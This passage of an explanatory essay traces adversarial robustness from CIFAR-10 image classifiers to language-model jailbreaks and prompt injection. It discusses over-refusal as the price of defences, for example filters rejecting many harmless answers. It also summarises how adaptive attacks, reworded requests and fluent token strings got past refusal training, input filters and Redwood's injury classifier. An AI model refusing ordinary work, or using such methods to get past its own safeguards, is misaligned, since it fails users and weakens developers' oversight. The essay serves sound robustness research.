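| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, newer generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, in which adding real images alone raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points. Hardly any method has made progress without added images. The best network on the list that trained only on the original 50,000 images scores 58.09%, less than a point above the 2020 figure in the first row. The people who argued from 2018 that adversarial training lacked data were right on that point.

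From 2021, most of the added images were artificial. Researchers trained an image generator, used it to produce millions of new images, and ran adversarial training on the enlarged set. The best results use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, presumably because the generators were trained on the CIFAR-10 training set.

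A generator trained on only 50,000 images can help a classifier trained on the same 50,000. It cannot add facts about cats that are missing from those images, but it produces many plausible images that lie between them. Adversarial training needs this dense coverage because the classifier has to be right on every image within a set distance of each training example. Schmidt and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2018, when they wrote that a method with built-in knowledge of images might need fewer of them. Such a method could get that knowledge from a good generator.

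The quality of the generated images mattered more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images in 2021 raised robust accuracy by only 1.9 points, or about 0.3 points per doubling. In 2023 a newer generator added 4.6 points with half as many images. The pattern was the same for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, which reached 60.73% with 1 million images, 63.38% with 100 million, and 67.31% with 20 million from the newer generator. These papers differed in other aspects of training, so the generator may not account for all of the gain.

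The extrapolation from Carmon and colleagues' results, at about 2 points of robust accuracy per doubling of the data, came close to the 2024 record partly by luck. By 2021 the gain from doubling the data alone had dropped far below 2 points. Better generators and larger networks made up the difference, which nobody could have predicted from the 2019 results.

Robust accuracy has risen slowly with network size. Bartoldson and colleagues have two entries on the leaderboard, both trained with 300 million generated images. The smaller network, 82 layers deep and 8 times the basic width, scores 71.59%. The larger, 94 layers deep and 16 times the basic width, scores 73.71%. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width, so the larger network scores 2.1 points higher with about 4.6 times as many parameters. Changing the architecture at a fixed size has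 helped even less. *Robust Principles* redesigned the 70-layer network and gained 0.4 points over *Better Diffusion Models*.

### Other datasets, and the price in clean accuracy

Researchers have worked hardest on CIFAR-10, so its results give a flattering picture of robustness. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* covers 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows the highest AutoAttack score in each ranking and how much clean accuracy robust models lose on average compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

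| Test and budget | Best AutoAttack score | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |

All four of the leading models use MeanSparse, which lost ground to adapted attacks on CIFAR-10, so these scores are probably a little high.

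The L2 result comes closest to what a casual reader would call solved, with 87 of 100 images still classified correctly under attack, but its attack budget is the weakest of the four. The best CIFAR-100 network has the lowest robust accuracy, about the same as Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had in 2017. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 real photographs instead of 5,000.

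RobustBench's ImageNet ranking also leaves out some strong results. In 2024 a team led by Zeyu Wang ran adversarial training on a very large collection of web images and reported higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than any model in the ranking. More data of the right kind seems to help on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10.

The measured loss of clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifier a robust model is compared with. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary classifier recorded on its dataset, and found an average loss of 12 points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 18 on ImageNet and 29 on CIFAR-100. Some of those classifiers were trained on very large private collections of photographs, and many have better architectures, so robustness accounts for only part of the difference. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but exact matches exist for only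 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models, and for many of the others Bunzel had to use a related network. Two architectures common in adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-94-16, have no published score from ordinary training.

Bunzel's comparison over time is less reliable. It gives 93.57% as the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 2018, although the same study reports 96% for a wide network design from 2016. Bunzel acknowledges that the reference lists came from a website whose new owners had trimmed them. The early years of the comparison therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust.

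Among the ten most robust models on each dataset, clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the 186 robust models beat their matched ordinary network, each by about 0.4 points.

Some developers have reduced the loss of clean accuracy by combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. Two such mixtures on the CIFAR-10 list both have clean accuracy of 95.2%, with robust accuracy of 68.1% and 69.7%. Compared with the best single network of the same generation, they are about 2 points more accurate on ordinary images and 1 to 3 points less accurate under attack.

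The trade of accuracy on ordinary images for robustness has improved more than these averages suggest. Mądry's network made fewer errors overall than an ordinary one only if attackers supplied at least 16% of its images. The 2024 record network gains 73.7 points on attacked images. If an ordinary network of similar design scores 95.3% on unattacked images, the record network loses 1.7 points on them and breaks even when about 2% of images are attacked. Against the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%, it loses 5.8 points and breaks even at about 7%. Most image classifiers face a far smaller share of attacked images than 2%, but a filter that blocks forbidden pictures could plausibly face that many.

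### A predicted limit near 90%

To find out how much further the same methods could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted what they describe as the first scaling laws for adversarial training. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's score to the resources that went into it, and researchers use it to predict the scores of networks that nobody has trained yet. The laws in this study account for the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated images.

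The laws were immediately useful for improving on earlier record networks, which had wasted computation through a poor balance between network size and amount of training. A better balanced network beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for inference. This network appears to be the smaller of the two leaderboard entries, which scores half a point more than *Robust Principles* with less than a third of the parameters.

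The scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will keep growing slowly and then level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not a practical way to get far beyond their own 74%.

The two leaderboard entries from the paper that set the 2024 record suggest how slow the approach would be. The smaller network is 18.4 points short of 90% robust accuracy and the larger one 16.3, so 4.6 times as many parameters removed about 11% of the shortfall. If every further 4.6-fold increase removed another 11% of what remained, a network would need over 400 times as many parameters as the 2024 record holder to reach 80%. This is a crude estimate from two networks with the same training data, and adding data along with parameters would reduce the number of parameters needed. It does explain why the paper uses the word "impractical".

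Bartoldson and colleagues then ran a small test with people, using the images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They say this is because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. An attacker who may change every value of a 32-by-32 picture by 8 steps can sometimes turn a blurry deer into something a person would also call a horse, but the scoring rule still counts "horse" as an error.

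Goodfellow had justified the norm ball by arguing that all images inside it have the same label. By this estimate, that assumption fails for about a tenth of CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. Fort raised the same doubt in 2025 using two images and a lecture audience, but the human test is stronger evidence for it.

A score of 74% means that the best network misclassifies about 26 of every 100 images under AutoAttack. If people would misclassify 10 of the 100, and those 10 are all among the 26, then about two fifths of the network's failures are on images the attack has altered so much that people get them wrong too. The other 16 are mistakes on images that people still recognise, which leaves the network 16 points below human accuracy.

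This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie more than twice the perturbation budget apart. The findings can both be true, because Yang and colleagues measured distances only between photographs in the dataset. A picture can look like a horse and still be far from every horse photograph in the dataset, which contains only a few thousand of the possible ones.

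Calling the scores so far a plateau is premature. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their curve, and the predicted ceiling is 16 points above the highest measured score. An estimate of where a rising curve will flatten can shift a lot with small changes in the data or the formula. Their scaling laws also describe the methods of 2024. The newer image generators of 2023 produced a jump that a curve fitted to the 2021 results would hardly have predicted, and another change of that kind could move the ceiling.

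The human test gives some independent evidence for a limit of roughly 90%, but it was small, and its images were designed to fool a network. Images designed to fool people might lower their score further, though nobody can check this by computing gradients through a person. If the limit exists because the attack spoils some images, it is a property of the test rather than of neural networks, and a classifier that reached 90% would have solved the CIFAR-10 version of the problem. Current methods are far below that.

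### The 2021 forecasting contest

In 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had worked on certified defences, paid for dated, numerical predictions, which the field had lacked. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, posted on his blog Bounded Regret on 18 August 2021, reports that the group commissioned six questions for professional forecasters, two about geopolitics and four about what AI systems would be able to do. The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to the accuracy of their predictions, and each AI question carried $5,000 in prizes.

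For one of the four questions, the forecasters predicted the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They predicted 70.4% for June 2022, and the result was 66.6%.

The forecast missed by 3.8 points, and the result lay inside the forecasters' 90% interval, though near its edge. The miss looks worse given that the record had already reached 66.56% in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by almost 4 points, but it did not change.

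Their prediction was still sensible. The record had climbed 7 points in roughly the two years before the contest, and they assumed that pace would continue for another year. But most of the 7 points came from bigger networks and from improvements in training with extra real images. Researchers had largely exhausted those sources of improvement by 2021, and the next large gain needed the better image generators that came in 2023.

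The forecasters also came close to looking right because AutoAttack overestimated one network's robustness. The network with the differential-equation block, presented at a leading conference in December 2021, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have beaten the forecast half a year early. It was built from the network that held the record of 66.56%. When testers made adversarial examples against the original network and tried them on the new one, the new network's accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original's score. Forecasting a robustness score therefore also involves predicting which attacks people will try.

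The record passed 70.4% in 2023, standing at about 70.7% in the middle of that year and 73.7% a year later. RobustBench shows no further change by June 2025. If the record had risen every year by the 3.8 points that the forecasters expected in the first year, it would have reached 74.2% in 2023, 78.1% in 2024 and 81.9% in 2025. Extending the 2021 trend would therefore have given forecasts about 4 points too high in each of the first three years and 8 points too high in the fourth.

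### Why the mathematics forecast missed in the other direction

The same contest covered four benchmarks, and robust accuracy was the only one where the result fell below the forecast. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%, far above their 90% range. They predicted 57.1% on a test of specialist knowledge, where the result was 67.5%, and 73.0% on a test of video recognition, where the result was 75.3%.

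The gap on MATH later grew. The forecasters expected about 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. The record was 69.6% in June 2023, and by 2025 the best models solved over 97% of a 500-problem subset of MATH.

The size of the 2022 miss is partly due to timing. Google's researchers published the 50.3% result on 30 June, the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics as well as robustness. A single date is a noisy way to judge a forecast on either subject, but the later years leave no doubt about the direction.

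In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a contestant who finished 70th of 146 reviewed their forecasting mistakes. They had underestimated how many easy improvements were available once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. They had also ignored how quickly models usually master new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, for example, models surpassed human performance in about a year and a half.

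The difference in how much work had already gone into each benchmark may explain much of the contrast. MATH was new in 2021, and few people had tried hard to beat it. Thousands of papers had already tried to improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the easy gains had been found. A forecaster who knew only the age of each benchmark could have predicted that scores would rise quickly on MATH and slowly on CIFAR-10.

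Scores on MATH rose partly as a by-product of companies building larger language models for many purposes. A larger general-purpose model does not improve the CIFAR-10 record, which rises only when someone uses the computation needed to adversarially train a network on 32-by-32 images. The benchmarks also differ in that math problems stay fixed, while adversarial images are altered to fool the model being tested.

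Steinhardt found the results worrying because they suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly and safety slowly. The contest was weak evidence for a general rule, since it covered a single year and had four questions, one of them on robustness. Later results are consistent with slow progress on safety, as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose 7 points from mid-2022 to mid-2025.

### A forecast about unrestricted attackers

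The contest concerned attackers who stay inside the norm ball. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a more ambitious question: *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* At one point, the combined forecast of 77 users had a median date of 25 August 2026, with the middle half of the probability between July 2024 and July 2029 and 16.7% on a date after 2030.

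The median date forecast on Metaculus has passed without a solution. An unrestricted attacker can use any image, including one that differs from a test image by no more than 8/255, so a classifier that resists such an attacker should also do very well inside the norm ball. The best classifier on the leaderboard still fails there on a quarter of the smallest and most studied images in the field, and part of that failure remains after allowing for spoiled images. The missed median does not refute the forecasters, who left half of their probability for later dates. Their forecast shows that several years after the failures of 2018, a crowd with no defence of its own to promote still thought an early solution about as likely as not.

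## How language models resemble and differ from image classifiers under attack

When chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, researchers had been attacking image classifiers for nine years. That history was the obvious basis for forecasts about chatbots, if the two problems were similar enough. Some people who know both fields think language is the harder case. Others think it gives defenders advantages they didn't have with images.

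A language model takes a text, split into short pieces called tokens, and extends it one token at a time. Chatbot developers train the model further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce the forbidden output anyway.

### Matching the parts

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A test image, within the perturbation budget | Any text that fits into the model's input |
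| What counts as an error | A wrong label from a fixed list | Output that the developer trained the model to refuse |
| What settles whether it is an error | The label in the dataset | A person, or a program acting as judge |
| Usual score | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
| Price of a defence | Lower clean accuracy | Ordinary requests refused or answered worse |

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden output. If an attacker gets answers to 30 of 100 such requests, the rate is 30%, and the model has withstood the other 70%. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) point out that the 70% is only an upper bound on the defence's strength, just like a measured robust accuracy.

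### What carries over

Kim and colleagues also tested how far the likeness goes, using an unambiguous rule that outputs must not contain the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word and trained three small chat models to avoid it. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question. They then searched for strings of tokens that would make the models use the word when added to a question. Under this attack, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

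Kim and colleagues then adversarially trained the models on ten of these strings. The retrained models withstood ten new strings every time, but those strings came from a search against the earlier versions. When the search was repeated against the retrained models, the models avoided the word in only 0%, 7.7% and 8.7% of cases. Image networks trained on one-step attacks had failed in the same way. The training did make attacks harder to find. For one model, the search took about 2,300 steps instead of 500.

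A weak attack can make a language model look more robust than it is, as happened with image classifier defences that masked gradients. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran two published text attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, even with 30 tokens under the attacker's control. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were poor, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They used brute force to find short inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a particular unlikely token, then checked whether the attacks could find any input that did the same. The better attack solved 11% of the tests, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks failed most tests that were known to have solutions,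 their low success rate on Vicuna is very little evidence that it was robust.

The third similarity is that attackers can reuse a successful attack. Goodfellow's test set attack showed how much an attacker gains by repeating a single input that the model gets wrong. A jailbreak is even easier to reuse, because anyone can copy text. Attacks also transfer between language models, as they do between image classifiers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, noted that strings found on freely available models also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters were secret.

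### No limit on the input, no agreed wrong output

In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers were. Carlini and Tramèr had already broken many of the defences proposed for image classifiers.

One argument that language models differ from image classifiers starts with the norm ball, a limit on changes to an image that roughly ensured an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat. A chatbot's forbidden output is forbidden whatever the user types, so an attacker doesn't have to preserve anything in the input, and there is no natural limit on changes to it. Much of what worked for images is lost as a result, because without a limit nobody can say what a proof should cover or where adversarial training should stop searching. Attackers may also have the model's parameters,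 in which case they can train it a little further until it stops refusing.

Jain and colleagues agree that the limit on how much an attacker may change the input should be dropped, and they propose limiting the attacker's computing instead. A defence would then be useful if it greatly raised the number of times an attacker has to run the model. This computing budget can be measured, but it doesn't cover people who write jailbreaks by hand.

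Attacks on language models also lack a formal definition of error, because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Rando and colleagues observe that people without special knowledge struggle to judge whether a set of bomb instructions would work. Some cases are odd under any definition, such as when a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, and the model produces forbidden output but reveals nothing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers forbid different things. One widely used benchmark counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, though some developers never trained their models against it. A low score there may reflect a design choice rather than weakness against attacks.

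Kim and colleagues divide a defence into two steps, defining the forbidden output and enforcing that definition. In their experiment with "purple", the definition was trivial, but training still failed to enforce it. Definitions used in practice are also flawed. When the researchers used the program that the benchmark HarmBench uses to recognise harmful output to filter answers on an ordinary reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of them, and the model's score dropped from 51.7% to 16.8%.

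### What an attack success rate measures

An image classifier's measured robust accuracy can only be too high, because anyone can check each successful attack. The exception is when an attack alters an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Measurements on language models lack this guarantee because most researchers use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge may label a harmless answer harmful, which makes the attack look stronger than it is.

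Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the size of the error. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and $u$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. If it flags 90% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second chatbot's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second chatbot looks much safer only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

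Judges may be much worse than that. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The sample makes judges look worse than they are in general, because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the answers marked as harmful are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

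The number of tries also matters. A chatbot's answers vary at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the next try. If each try works with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ tries works with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two methods. The new method scored 89% with the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one scored 31% with a single answer, so the two figures measure different things. In another study, a chatbot complied with 31% of supposedly harmful requests on the first try, without any attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and a different judge, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them.

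Some of those requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one request among the ten in the political activities category whose answer would clearly break the provider's rules.

When a defence for an image classifier survived an attacker who could change the image without limit, that was a sign of a faulty test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not work for chatbots, because attackers can already enter any text and automatic attacks still often fail where people succeed.

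Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrower problems. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect reliably, or train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Because that input is known to exist, an attack that fails to extract the key has certainly missed something. Schwinn and colleagues concede that work on such tasks may drift away from real attackers, as work on the norm ball did. Rando and colleagues accept loosely defined problems when the aim is to expose a real danger, but they also want narrow, formal problems for scientific progress.

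### What the defender gains

In the standard test of robustness, an image classifier must label every picture correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs and may refuse to answer. Rando and colleagues give this as the best reason to expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than attacks on classifiers. A classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, while instructions for explosives are unwelcome in any context. Rando and colleagues counter that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that look innocent. Robust accuracy has no trivial solution, but a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the difficulty for chatbots is in resisting attacks while staying useful.

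An attack on a chatbot can also be detected from the chatbot's answer. An image classifier outputs only a label, and a wrong label such as "cat" is still a valid one, so a filter has nothing to detect. A chatbot has to produce the forbidden text in full before an attacker can use it, so a second program can check the text first. This works perfectly for the banned word, and it was the only defence Kim and colleagues considered that worked. They also filtered outputs with a program that scores toxicity, on a benchmark that uses the same program as its judge. Toxicity fell to zero, from between 32% and 92% depending on the model, and the models did as well as before on reading comprehension. The drop to zero was guaranteed because the filter and the judge were the same program. It shows that filtering outputs is easy once harmful text has been defined, so the defence depends entirely on the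 definition. An attacker can still aim for harmful text that the filter doesn't recognise.

Filters on the input have a weaker case. Automatic attacks on text tend to produce gibberish, which a language model finds improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the filter computes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and rejects the text if this average surprise is too high. Jain and colleagues found that the filter stopped practically every attack string they tried, and that attackers who knew of it could not easily produce strings that were both fluent and effective. It also stopped about one in ten ordinary requests. Rewording each request with a second model cut the success rate against Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as without an attack, and made the answers roughly 10% worse.

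The next year, Kim and colleagues designed attacks to beat both defences. They got past the surprise filter by making the request as a whole look ordinary, and they got past the rewording step too. Behind these filters, the models had avoided "purple" in nearly every case, but now they did so only between 0% and 37.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues had also tested a stricter filter that checks a text in short stretches, which should stop a request that looks ordinary only on average. Even so, within about six months, two promising defences had failed as the image detectors had.

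Automated attacks take more computation against language models than against image classifiers, which helps the defender. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust a pixel slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to try replacements. Jain and colleagues estimated that a text attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an image attack. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that an image filling the space of 32 tokens has about $10^{362507}$ possible versions, compared with $10^{128}$ for text of that length. Their text search took about 12 times as much computation as their image search.

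The computation needed to attack a language model also makes defence harder, because adversarial training needs a fresh supply of attacks. Crafting a single string could take hours on several processors, so Jain and colleagues trained on jailbreak attempts written by people instead. The automated attack then succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. Human attackers don't need this computation, and Rando and colleagues report that they still outdo automated attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks do better on image classifiers. Automated attacks are also effective against chatbots that accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues succeeded in every attempt on four such models by altering the image.

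A company that runs its chatbot as a service can hide the parameters, change the model at any time and monitor how customers use it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its tests partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Goodfellow had wished for classifiers that keep changing, and a provider that patches its chatbot every few weeks comes close to that. These measures don't protect a model whose parameters are public.

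### Whether the image record is a fair guide

Jain and colleagues argued against relying too heavily on the comparison with image classifiers. They think that studying white-box attackers with small perturbation budgets has taught the field what it could about images, and that real products such as Apple's Face ID already depend on secret parameters. A defence that only makes the search for an attack harder is useless for images, because gradient attacks defeat it, but might be of some use for text. They wrote that better search methods for text would return language to a state like that of computer vision, but left open whether anyone would find such methods.

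Rando and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that defending classifiers against norm-bounded attacks was the easier problem, because errors were clearly defined and the attacker was limited, yet the field has not solved it in over a decade. Although they accept that newer chatbots are harder to attack on average, they see hardly any progress in the worst case. They think secrecy mainly keeps outsiders from finding out how good a defence is. A provider can change a model without notice, and outsiders then cannot tell whether it became robust or merely started blocking one known attack.

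*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), by Schwinn and three others, warned that the overestimates of robustness seen in vision could recur with language models. In their 2025 paper, Schwinn and colleagues still feared this, and added that the overestimates might go uncorrected because breaking a language defence takes so many resources that few outsiders would try. Eight months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that some outsiders had used adaptive attacks to get past defences against jailbreaks.

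The experiment with "purple" suggests that the image record is a good guide for a model on its own, facing an attacker who knows its parameters. It probably understates the risk, since image attackers could only change an image within a fixed limit. The record has no counterpart to a hosted chatbot with filters, account checks and frequent updates. The closest comparison is the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, but those looked for faint traces of tampering, while a text filter looks for the forbidden content itself. The filter is still a neural network that makes errors, so a patient attacker should expect some input to get through, but how long that takes depends on how often attempts succeed. If one try in 10,000 works and the provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker needs about 1,000 accounts. CIFAR-10 results don't show whether the true rate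 is one in 10,000 or one in ten.

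## 2022 to 2026: what the image record predicted for language models, and what happened

Several researchers used the image record to forecast how well language models would withstand adversarial attacks. One team had tested the optimistic view on a small scale before ChatGPT appeared.

### Forecasts drawn from images

The most explicit forecast came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, in March 2023. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, its researchers wrote that the safety community had often assumed robustness would come by itself as AI systems grew more capable and general. They named no one who held that view, so, like Goodfellow's list of myths, this is weak evidence of what others expected.

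They also gave a 20% chance that people would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough for much of the world economy to depend on it. They gave a 45% chance that people would solve it after that point and a 35% chance that no one ever would.

The forecasters counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It could still count as solved if an attacker could always trick an AI system into giving up an extra 10% in a trade. This definition tolerates far more errors than a target for CIFAR-10 accuracy, but it also allows the attacker to use any method. The forecast gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive with the problem unsolved, and it can't be scored until people agree that such AI has arrived.

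The FAR.AI researchers had two main reasons. A decade of work on image classifiers had brought limited progress, and their own experiments with the board game Go had weakened the hope that very capable systems would be robust. They had trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. A later adversary won 76% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, about 5,000 times as many as it needs to be strongly superhuman. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because a Go program trains against an opponent that plays to win.

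They allowed that the problem might be solved, because new ideas are hard to predict and more capable systems are often somewhat more robust. They also thought that, once large sums depended on AI, far more money would go into robustness research and AI systems might do part of the work. They would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but found it very plausible that newer attacks would.

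Three months later, Carlini and colleagues made a narrower conjecture that a better automated attack on text "may be able to induce harmful output" in a model trained to avoid it. Their main evidence was that models that accept pictures were easy to attack. These models convert pictures and words into the same kind of internal numbers, so the attacks showed that some internal inputs do produce harmful output. It was not yet known whether ordinary text could produce similar inputs.

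In 2023, within a year of the conjecture, Zou and others published a stronger text attack. Jain and colleagues measured its success rate at 79% against the chatbot Vicuna, where the older attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time. The two tests counted success differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The conjecture was cautiously worded, and a failed attack could never have refuted it.

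### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had tried adversarial training on language in 2022. It wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never made a certain kind of mistake, even when people tried to cause one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment.

The system read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which must not injure any character. One language model, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A second, with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury and rejected it if the estimate was too high. The researchers attacked and retrained only this second model, the classifier. It began with about 166,000 labelled examples, and they then ran three rounds of attacks:

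1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier.
2. GPT-3 reworded the successful ones, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements.

After each round, people labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

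Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure in the classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes for the original classifier to 44 minutes for the final one. With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26.

Readers also liked the filtered stories about as well as the unfiltered ones. The researchers set the filter so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the first model could propose another sentence each time.

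Adversarial training made no difference on ordinary data. The researchers tested the original and final classifiers on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two of those.

Redwood Research published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in September 2022. The team wrote that it "fell well short" of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher had written a sentence describing a plainly fatal injury. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass.

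The team also suspected that some of the measured gains came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks without becoming more robust to others. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks had failed in a similar way.

Redwood Research did not regard this as proof that adversarial training fails on language. The classifier was small and could not learn the adversarial examples even after training. Many of these were borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before, so the classifier saw few blatant ones. The team also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the tool, and more frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new tricks. These excuses are reasonable, but a capable team with a narrow task and a clear definition of failure had hoped to eliminate failures and instead doubled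 the attacker's effort.

### What a forecaster could have said in late 2022

By late 2022, attackers had directly tested 34 of the image defences counted earlier. Two had proved as robust as their inventors claimed. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next defence a chance of

$$\frac{2+1}{34+2} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8\%$$

This figure is as rough as the earlier 3% for defences other than adversarial training, because the 34 tests were neither independent nor a random sample. A defence counted as a survivor if its score did not fall, but both survivors still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

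Applying the 8% figure to language models adds more uncertainty. Defenses should be less likely to survive because attackers on chatbots have no perturbation budget, but more likely to survive because chatbots can refuse to answer. A sensible forecaster would have given a range of 2% to 20%, with 8% as the central estimate.

The image record also supported some broader predictions about language models:

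1. Most published defences will fail when somebody designs an attack for them.
2. Larger models will become more robust only slowly unless developers also train them against attacks.
3. Average behaviour will improve faster than behaviour under the worst attack.
4. The practical gains will come from filters and monitoring around the model.

The evidence for these predictions was uneven. The number of broken defences made the first nearly safe. The second had support from Carmon and colleagues, who found that ordinary training on eleven times as many images left robust accuracy at zero. The third rested mainly on Steinhardt's forecasting contest, in which AI systems exceeded the forecasts on mathematics but fell short of the one on robustness. The CIFAR-10 record alone would have suggested the opposite, because the gap between clean and robust accuracy was shrinking.

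The prediction about filters had the least support. Goodfellow had argued in 2019 that a fixed model could not resist attacks on its own, but Carlini and Wagner had broken all ten detectors they tested.

### Twelve defences, no survivors

The best test of the first prediction came in October 2025 with *The Attacker Moves Second*. Carlini, Tramèr and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups attacked twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most targeted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a language model reading it for a user will obey them.

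The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates under attacks adapted to each defence.

| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
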